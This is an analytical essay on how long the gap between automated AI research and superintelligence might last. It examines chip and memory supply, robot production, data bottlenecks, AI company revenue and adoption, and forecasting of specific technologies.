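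Anthropic borrowed almost none of this directly. A separate company buys the TPUs with investors' money and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which sells the TPU systems, covers most of the investors' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of that $30 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee. Google gives similar support to the data centres. Hutcheson concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. His best evidence is the $4.5 billion, because those lenders were relying on Anthropic to pay and on the resale value of the chips.

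Executives who rent out chips disagree. The Information describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a projection that demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would take almost $7 trillion to meet. The two views apply to different periods. Lenders can clearly find tens of billions of dollars for one laboratory today, but five of the largest technology companies were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to invest more than their businesses brought in, so further growth will increasingly depend on borrowing. Guarantees from Broadcom and Google also depend on those companies' own finances, which would suffer in the same crash as Anthropic's.

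A company that had automated its research and could show the results would presumably find it easier to raise money. The delay in raising money is one of the few that success in AI research could remove almost at once.

Memory is a harder problem, because a shortage can stop companies from building data centres they have the money for. The software developer Martin Alderson cites a standard memory module whose price rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He thinks shortages of power, chips, memory and building workers cause most data centre delays, and that investor hesitation has little to do with them. Until more memory is available, he argues, no amount of money will get a new AI data centre running. Component prices were still rising in July 2026, when TSMC gave them as one reason for its caution about consumer markets. AI companies can outbid phone and computer makers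 for memory, but once they have taken what they can, further growth depends on new memory factories.

Chinese developers would run short of chips much sooner. One of the country's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. That fourteenfold difference in capacity equals about three years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. A Chinese laboratory that automated its research at the same time as an American one could therefore take longer to reach superintelligence, unless it could improve its software without many experiments.

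### More computing from the factories that exist

Existing production lines could provide some of the faster growth. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre chips, shifting work between processes, and getting more wafers out of each fab. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 66% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 22%. If TSMC gave all of its smartphone capacity to AI, the output of high-performance chips might rise by about a third. That would help, but it equals only a few months of growth at the current pace.

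Better designs could increase chip supply further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or increases the number of chips that factories produce. The chip technology loop is slower than the software loop but much faster than the production loop, because a manufacturer can make a better design on machines it already owns. If automated engineers designed a chip that did twice as much research per wafer, supply would in effect double as soon as the new design replaced the old one on the production line. The engineers would still have to wait months for each batch of test chips.

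Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025. Over the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more memory and faster connections, which matter more than arithmetic speed when a model generates text.

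The second finding means that the number of automated researchers could grow much faster than a count of H100-equivalents suggests. The gain is smaller for experiments, because many of them consist of training models and depend more on arithmetic speed. It would therefore ease a shortage of labour more than a shortage of experiment compute, and automated research is unlikely to be short of labour.

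Large data centres have also been getting more computing from each watt. Epoch AI reports that their record computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while their record power capacity has doubled every ten months. Together, those rates imply about 40% more computing per watt each year, which would make electricity a weaker limit than it first appears.

Manufacturing progress improves chips slowly. After five to seven years' work, TSMC's A14 process will let chips run 10–15% faster than the company's current best process does, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed, and will fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. Designers can achieve larger gains by specialising a chip for the models it will run, but the chip may then suit later model architectures badly. That risk grows if automated researchers keep inventing new architectures.

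### Robots and the industrial explosion

Forethought's third loop requires building things. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, describes how physical production might speed up. At first AI would direct human workers through headsets or phones, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and a fully automated industrial base using today's physical technology might be able to copy itself about once a year. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

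A doubling every year is slower than the current growth in chip supply. Supply can grow this fast because chipmaking is drawing money, workers, electricity and memory from an economy about a hundred times larger than AI investment, and that can't continue for long. A self-copying industrial base could keep doubling after those resources ran out. It would matter little in the first few years of the gap but might decide the outcome if the gap lasted ten years.

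There are also very few robots to start from. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

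In their analysis, robot production is limited by how quickly factories can be built and by the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. New robot factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China, if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can be quicker. The world currently makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms, so they should be able to expand much faster than chip manufacturers, whose tolerances are in nanometres.

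Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Both assumptions make their estimates too low for a world with automated research. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of the same question, guesses that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter argues that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin while facing the same physical obstacles, which suggests that better management can do a lot to overcome them. But SpaceX still took many years to build its rockets, and a billion humanoids a year is at least a hundred times the figure Denain and Rivière consider plausible.

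Even if the guess is right, it can't shorten the gap, because it describes what happens after superintelligence. An industrial explosion can make superintelligence arrive sooner only if AI that is good at research, but not yet superhuman at everything, can already run factories and control robots. Automating AI research doesn't guarantee that, because a system might be very good at redesigning neural networks and still be very bad at installing a lithography machine.

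Past surges in demand give a rough idea of how much an emergency effort could speed up growth in chip supply. Denain and Rivière compared growth before and after such surges, including those for fighter planes in the Second World War and for drones after the invasion of Ukraine. American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. In the cases closest to robotics, the annual growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. If the same happened to chips, growth of 2.5-fold a year would rise to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take about four to five and a half years. This is probably too optimistic, because demand for chips has been surging since 2023 and the industry may have already had most of the boost. Synthetic rubber is a less encouraging precedent, since building that industry from almost nothing took four years even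 with the American government's full backing.

### When chips decide the length of the gap

Whether growth in chip supply matters depends on how much automated researchers need experiments. If better software proportionally reduces the compute that experiments need, software could improve a thousandfold in ten weeks to about three years without new chips, assuming returns to research effort (r) of 1. Most of that range is shorter than the time it takes to build a fab. Chip supply would then have little effect on the gap, except through the chips a company had at the start and those it could take from others.

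If experiments never need less computing, the same improvement would take decades or centuries with a fixed stock of chips. It would take far less time if the stock grew. The table below repeats that pessimistic calculation with r at 1, but lets the ceiling on the pace of research rise in proportion to the stock of chips. The last row assumes that spending on chips stops growing, that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year and that no chips wear out.

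| Growth in the stock of chips | Time to a thousand times more chips | Thousandfold better software, ceiling of 32 | Thousandfold better software, ceiling of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 5 years | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Threefold a year | 6.3 years | 3.2 years | 5 years |
| Twofold a year | 10 years | 4.4 years | 7.3 years |
| Spending stays flat | 21 years | 5.4 years | 11 years |

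In this case chip supply largely determines the length of the gap. With a ceiling of 4, the gap is about seven years longer with flat spending than with fourfold growth. But it is still a matter of years in every row, even though the assumptions are about as unfavourable to automated researchers as the evidence allows. The automated researchers would also have far more chips at the end of the gap than at the beginning, so they could train larger models as well as more efficient ones.

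Factory lead times can delay a surge in chip supply by two to five years, so a gap of several decades would need another cause. Superintelligence might require software a million times better instead of a thousand times, which would take about 37 years with flat spending and a ceiling of 4. Or chip supply might almost stop growing because investors lost their money, governments agreed on a limit, or a war stopped production in Taiwan.

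## Whether capability gains need real-world data and deployment

Improving a model takes training data as well as chips. A company could automate all of its research and still be unable to make its models much better at medicine, management or engineering if the data needed to learn those skills comes only from doing the work. Slow adoption would then lengthen the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence.

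*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the fullest case that capability gains need real-world data and deployment. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues that models become good at what they have practised, and that AI companies lack the data to practise most things. He thinks that in many fields the data doesn't exist at all, so a more efficient way of learning wouldn't help. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated company's models to score better and better on its own tests without becoming much more capable outside them. He warns readers that his claims are bombastic. He still thinks superintelligence is possible, but expects it to come from a long, laborious process of finding customers and collecting data.

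### Text, demonstrations and trial and error

Models learn in three main ways. In pretraining, a model predicts the next fragment of an enormous body of text, and so learns much of what people have written down. Developers then train it to imitate experts' step-by-step demonstrations of tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

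Reinforcement learning works especially well in mathematics and programming because a computer can quickly and cheaply check a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests. Checking an answer is also easier than finding one, so a model can learn to solve problems that no expert could have shown it how to solve. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how AI can write many maths problems, keep the ones whose solutions pass the check, and use them to train later models. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours through a similar kind of practice.

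In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains that trial and error isn't enough by itself, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce the success. A thousand attempts give a model about ten successes to learn from if it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, but almost certainly none if it solves it once in a billion. Companies therefore pay for demonstrations first. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and grading criteria and explain their thinking.

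### Work that a computer can't easily grade

Most professional work gives a model much less to learn from than coding exercises do. A coding exercise takes minutes, so a model can attempt it thousands of times in a day, but it may take years to find out whether a company was right to buy a competitor. Even then, the result is a single success or failure that hardly shows which of thousands of decisions mattered. Other feedback comes sooner but is unreliable. For example, a patient may recover despite the wrong treatment. Some feedback is expensive because getting it may require an engineer to build a prototype and break it.

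People also write down little of how they do their jobs. For most work, Reed argues, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing it. A model trained on this text is like a chess program trained on match reports but not on any games. Programming is an exception because the text programmers write is the work itself. Reed suggests asking a model about a board game such as Dominion. The model can write convincing strategy advice because there is plenty of it online, but that doesn't mean it can choose winning moves.

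Scientific judgement is also hard to turn into a test. An introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with the mathematician Terence Tao gives an example from astronomy. The Sun-centred model of the solar system was once less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, so a program that scored theories by their accuracy would have rejected it. The model survived because of judgement that nobody can fully explain.

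Automatic grading can mislead even in programming. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test.

Reed's most speculative argument is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows whether customers want a product until someone offers it to them, so he thinks no simulation could supply the answer, however intelligent its designer. But this limit applies to human founders too, and an AI only has to be far better than the best of them to count as superintelligent.

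### Whether developers are running out of data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. They add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a model that is better than they are.

The study that Patel commissioned from Jerry Han suggests that past progress has depended heavily on data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute that small models needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, while newer training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can bring only limited gains. Careful selection may also matter less for large models, which can tolerate more poor text.

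In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues that a shortage of text wouldn't stop progress once AI had taken over the research. His reason is that software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so a software explosion doesn't depend on a growing supply of either. If he is right, the 2028 projection is more relevant to when the gap starts than to how long it lasts.

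AI developers are buying data that the internet lacks. According to Transformer, their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year within two years, and some guesses put data generation at about 20% of their compute. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the data-generation industry at $10 billion and describes how it works. A supplier divides the economy into increasingly narrow jobs, such as cross-border leveraged buyouts, and hires an expert in each job to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI agents can now help, for example by interviewing the expert.

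The experts needed to build training environments remain scarce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds these environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that one kind requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and that there are only so many good specialists to hire. He warned that going too fast would "just produce slop".

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treats the industry that builds skills into models one at a time as evidence against short timelines, since a model close to learning as people do wouldn't need this work. Reed makes the same argument from Mechanize's account of its work, in which an engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single failure. This is good evidence that today's models learn poorly, but weaker evidence about models that automated researchers might design.

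### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could speed up AI research even if most of its other abilities lagged behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make it useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, because better algorithms can make AI better at finding algorithms even if they don't make it better at law or management.

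Broad capabilities accelerate too if they keep gaining enough from each improvement in algorithms. Let E be the strength of the narrow loop, so that algorithmic efficiency accelerates when E is above 1. Let s measure how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. It is zero if the benefit stays the same and negative if the benefit shrinks. Broad capabilities accelerate only if:

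E + s > 1

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that E is 1.2 and s is −0.3. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms would be improving four times as fast as at the start, but each doubling would add only an eighth as much to broad capabilities. Broad capabilities would therefore be growing at half their original speed, even though progress would look like an intelligence explosion from inside the company.

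Nobody has measured s for broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that it is close to zero on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but most of the benchmarks in that index are easy to grade. They think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. It might bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly.

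Gains in one of the two kinds of capability might soon lead to gains in the other. A system working only to raise benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning as it is used, which would help in almost every field.

### Mathematics and freelance work compared

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on work that is hard to grade. They collected 240 projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the original brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as readily as the professional's. Detailed grading criteria had proved inadequate because a design could meet every written requirement and still fall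 below professional standards.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 projects private for testing, of which 2.5% is about six projects and 41.3% is about 95.

AI is still much further ahead in mathematics, where it has solved a Millennium Prize problem, than in these freelance projects. The best agent fails on most of the projects, half of which took a person less than a day and a half of work. One would expect this difference if narrow capabilities improved first. But the index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months on work that no automatic system could reliably grade, so the difficulty of checking work seems to delay progress without preventing it.

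The reason for the rise matters as much as its size. If models became more capable in general, Reed is wrong that each skill needs its own data. If companies bought training data for design, video and similar work, he may be right, but getting enough of it took them about a year.

The index also leaves out most of the work that Reed is concerned with, so an agent could complete every project in it and still be unable to run a department. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical jobs, projects that involved dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The brief and files had to contain everything an agent needed, so agents didn't need unwritten knowledge about the client.

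A direct test of transfer would be more informative. Patel's example of reasoning models, which began with school mathematics and simple code, doesn't settle whether skills transfer, because companies have since trained their models on many other fields. Reed has seen no compelling evidence of wide transfer after more than a year of heavy investment in reinforcement learning, and Davidson agrees that transfer still seems fairly limited. Neither cites a controlled experiment. A company could run one by training a model with reinforcement learning only on mathematics and code, and comparing its Remote Labor Index scores before and after.

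### A more efficient way of learning

Davidson's main reply to Reed is that today's models are the wrong guide to how much data future AI will need. He distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trains it. A network that AlphaZero has trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same algorithm can learn either game. Likewise, a physicist can't easily switch to medicine, but the brain's way of learning works for both subjects, even though it evolved for life on the savanna. He expects automated researchers to develop an algorithm that needs no more data than a person does, and thinks it would probably work in fields where they had never tried it.

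Current models learn from data far less efficiently than people do. Dwarkesh Patel of the Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions, or 50,000 to a million times as much. Patel notes that any head start from evolution had to fit in the human genome, which holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store a trained model.

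Building larger models would barely help. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, for a model's error in predicting text:

error = constant + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. If a company has divided its compute optimally between model size and data, the second term is about 0.8 times the third. An infinitely large model would eliminate the second term, so the third could grow to 1.8 times its original value without increasing the total error. That would reduce the text needed by a factor of eight or nine, but matching a person requires a factor of at least 50,000.

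Fully matching people's data efficiency would take 16 to 20 doublings. The software improvements in most forecasts are doublings in compute efficiency, which may not raise data efficiency much. Davidson says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved, and he isn't sure that ordinary training will ever match people. He has more hope for learning on the job. Models already learn much more efficiently from material they read while working than from training, though they can't yet build up expertise this way over months. He also expects automated researchers to try many entirely new approaches at once.

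Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Davidson replies that they could develop an algorithm on one group of digital tasks and test it on very different ones. An algorithm developed on coding and mathematics might have to learn World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and a government's old computer systems. If it managed all of these, it would probably manage an unfamiliar office job. This answer is convincing for work that produces results quickly, but weaker for work that takes years to judge, because the test would take years as well.

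Poor data efficiency may not matter much for common jobs. Patel argued in June 2026 that people have only one lifetime to learn, while a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Unusual problems that a company can't train for in advance are harder.

### Two delays that Davidson accepts

Davidson expects data to slow an intelligence explosion. Developers now improve their data mainly by drawing on human skill. They select the best writing on the internet, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer.

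The second delay comes from new inventions. Models are skilled at working with the transformer architecture because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs about it. If automated researchers replaced it, a few AI-written papers might be the only account of its successor. Models that need many examples would be less skilled with the new method than with the old one, and might temporarily fall below human researchers again. They could generate many examples to learn from, but this would take time and compute.

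Davidson would be surprised if these delays together made the explosion take more than twice as long. He also argues that the delays wouldn't stop the explosion from accelerating, because they make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. For example, if three successive steps that would have taken 12 months, 8 months and a little over 5 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still speeds up.

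The argument depends on the proportion staying roughly constant. If delays left the first step unchanged but made the second 1.5 times as long and the third 2.25 times as long, each step would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. This could happen if more capable systems had to learn from increasingly long tasks, whose results took longer to arrive. Davidson's best evidence against a large effect is that data in many areas has already come close to the level of top experts. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he considers plausible, the delay is probably small.

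### Simulations, recordings and use inside the company

Companies could try to create the missing experience in simulations. Sceptics see this as circular, because a model can't accurately simulate work it doesn't understand, and it won't understand the work without data from it. Transformer cites Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars, whose developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's. Progress took decades instead of hours because safety and practical considerations limited how fast each version could learn. The comparison applies a little less well to office work, where mistakes during practice are rarely fatal.

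Recordings of people at work would avoid the problem of inventing a realistic world. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce more than 300 years of experience in four months. But Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, the first few months of data would only be a beginning. He expects that the first attempt to use the data would fail, and that learning to use it properly would help prolong the takeoff by several more years.

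Employers may also refuse to share what gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson thinks an AI company could pay them more than their expected profits, or train a separate model that only they could use. He expects that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the software explosion. His estimate and Reed's are therefore perhaps a few years apart, although some sceptics expect the whole process to take 20 years or longer.

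AI companies can also learn from their own use of AI. Chan and colleagues note that these companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work, and when a model fails at a research task, the people best able to correct it see the failure. Reed accepts that this makes coding an exception, along with some marketing, communications and legal work. But he told Transformer that AI research also requires skills that take real experience to learn, such as coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. This is a good reason to expect automated research to take longer, and Davidson agrees that data might delay it significantly. However, the gap begins only once AI research is automated, and by then AI must already have learned those skills.

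For everything else, the delay depends on how much experience AI needs compared with a person. If it needs the same amount, Davidson's 1,000 volunteers would record several careers' worth in four months. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the low end of Patel's estimate for self-driving cars, the volunteers would need about 35 years to record the equivalent of one career. A company could shorten that to about four months by recruiting 100,000 accountants, but too few people run central banks or design chip factories to do the same for those jobs. Superhuman ability at such rare jobs could take far longer, unless AI could apply what it had learned from common ones.

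## Whether slow adoption delays superintelligence or only its effects

Slow adoption limits the data that AI developers can collect. It can also reduce their revenue, so they buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments, and superintelligence might come later. But people who talk about "deployment friction" often expect superintelligence to arrive no later than it otherwise would, and then take years to change hospitals, factories and power grids. That would delay its effects without lengthening the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence.

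### From customers to chips

You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better still. Adoption enters the loop when customers pay for AI to do more of their work. Developers rely on that income, and on investors' hopes of more, to sign contracts for computing capacity. Cloud companies then spend the money on chips and data centres.

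Because investors pay in advance, chip purchases depend less on what customers pay for AI today than on what investors think customers will pay later. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion and its revenue at $4.5 billion, so outside money covered more than half of its costs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. The whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, about a quarter of the investment projected for 2026. The cloud companies can afford this because they earn large profits from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, though their investments now take up most of those profits.

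Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue grew rapidly in 2026, but more slowly towards the end of the year. Anthropic's rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, so its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). But its annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and fourth-quarter revenue was running nearly 20% below the company's projections (EconoTimes 2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). OpenAI's revenue was still about 2.4 times as high as at the end of 2025, but its spending on compute has been growing threefold a year.

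Slow adoption is only one possible reason for the slowdown. In the spring Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying customers who ran into usage limits and outages. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice and high prices. While a company is rationing its product, its revenue depends on its supply of chips as well as on demand. OpenAI's stall is harder to explain by a chip shortage, but a customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic is still using AI, so one company's disappointing quarter is weak evidence about adoption as a whole.

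Revenue also understates the growth in use because prices are falling. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, customers could use ten times as much of the same AI a year later and still pay less.

Investors respond to signs of weak demand. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% on December 4, the day after news of OpenAI's missed targets, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). A report that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late also contributed, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the OpenAI news.

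### How much a shortage of revenue could lengthen the gap

Slower revenue growth would take time to affect the laboratories because they have already committed to so much spending. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and most of that is for compute and infrastructure. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup these costs. He warns that the company could struggle to pay if demand for its products is close to saturation.

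The earlier calculations for chip supply give a rough idea of the delay if spending on chips stopped growing on the day AI took over AI research. If experiments never needed less compute and returns to research effort (r) were 1, a thousandfold improvement in software would take about 5 to 11 years, compared with 3 to 5 years if the stock of chips kept tripling annually. Weak adoption would then add two to six years. If the compute needed for experiments fell in step with software progress, the same improvement would take three years or less without any new chips, and weak adoption would hardly matter. A financial crash could cause a longer delay, since spending might fall instead of levelling off.

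Adoption would matter more in the later years of a long gap. The leading laboratories can increase their compute for a while by taking chips from other users. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that after that, they could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if global spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth, which requires people to use AI. Slow adoption could therefore extend a five-year gap to ten years, but it could hardly lengthen a one-year gap, because the laboratories would already have most of the chips they needed.

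Automated research might also solve the revenue problem by producing much better products. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was a niche tool. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, before institutions had time to reorganise around them. You and Bye think it matters whether each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption, as ChatGPT and later coding agents did, or whether the market for AI as a whole eventually becomes saturated. They think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would adopt the existing ones.

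### Wide use and changed work

Even if AI capabilities arrive on time, their effects could still be late. AI's role in the economy is so far small compared with what it can do, with sales of $200 billion a year making up less than 0.2% of world output. But existing users are using much more of it. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that most of the company's revenue comes from the tokens customers consume, with a smaller part from subscriptions. The twelvefold rise in revenue in a year therefore suggests that customers are giving AI far more work, though agents also use tokens when they repeat steps without making progress.

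Neither figure shows how many organisations have changed the way they work. According to Epoch AI, 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge the use of a language model. That is nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The true share is probably higher, because some authors won't mention using a model. Yet a biologist who asks a model to tidy up a paper has adopted AI without making any experiment faster. A laboratory would gain more by letting AI choose its experiments and buying enough automated equipment to keep up with it. Surveys that count users would include both cases without distinguishing between them.

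Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In a 2025 passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people in a broad set of such fields rarely use even moderately complex machine learning and don't use transformers at all. Software engineers have adopted AI much faster, though Narayanan sees only a moderate rise in how fast companies release software.

Epoch AI has argued that American GDP figures leave out some of the growth connected with AI. If so, it is harder to tell slow adoption from useful work that statisticians haven't counted.

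Some of the delay is also due to the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Employers may be right not to replace staff with them. The small economic effect of today's AI is therefore poor evidence of how long institutions would take to adopt a system better than their best people. Unreliable work would no longer hold them back, though they would still have to deal with contracts, liability and old equipment.

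In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One essay can't establish a rule, but it is a reason to trust forecasts of superintelligence more than forecasts of its effects.

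### How hard particular technologies are to build

Denain and Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, think AI might quickly surpass human experts once it has automated AI research, but they argue that forecasters have neglected what happens next. Many people in the field assume that nanotechnology or spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light would follow within a few years. Denain and Ho point out that this assumes the main obstacle is a shortage of brilliant workers. Anyone would find a nuclear weapon harder to build than an axe, so when a technology arrives must depend on the technology itself as well as on the intelligence of its builders.

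They propose to study one technology at a time. A researcher would first define it concretely, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. The researcher would then state assumptions about the AI systems, such as how many there are, how fast they think and what machinery they can control. Finally, the researcher would estimate how long those systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. Changing the assumptions would show which ones affect the estimate.

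Economic growth is a poor substitute for this kind of estimate. A hundredfold rise in world output from AI wouldn't by itself show whether anyone could upload a brain or build a new biological weapon. Denain and Ho note that measured GDP growth could even fall during full automation because of how statisticians calculate it. Comparisons with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, show only that some physical things can multiply quickly.

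Denain and Ho argue that engineers have sometimes predicted technologies this far ahead. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuels could get a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes and that the failures might look much worse.

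Another objection is that people can't model a superintelligence. One reply is to model something weaker, such as a billion AI systems that each match top human experts. If those could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence still might, but the result would at least show which extra abilities it would need.

Denain and Ho know of only one public example of such work, a study of solar power by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* focuses on the energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth a day, because it has no other source of energy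 for making new ones.

Today's solar systems take roughly a year or more to pay back their energy, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder designed one to last a single year, with thin films instead of heavy panels. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, its payback time is 10.4 days. The factories need energy too, and in a fast-growing economy they are all young, so each has produced little over which to spread the cost of building it. Binder's figures for this design give:

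payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

Here g is the daily growth rate, which can be at most one divided by the payback time. Solving for g gives about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across his four designs, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with long transport delays.

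These figures describe a mature technology. Binder assumes abundant robot labour and decades of engineering progress, including solar cells that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. He estimates how fast the system could spread once it existed, but doesn't estimate how long AI would take to develop it, the question Denain and Ho most want answered. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings of the world's present power supply, though he expects substitutes or other sources to be possible.

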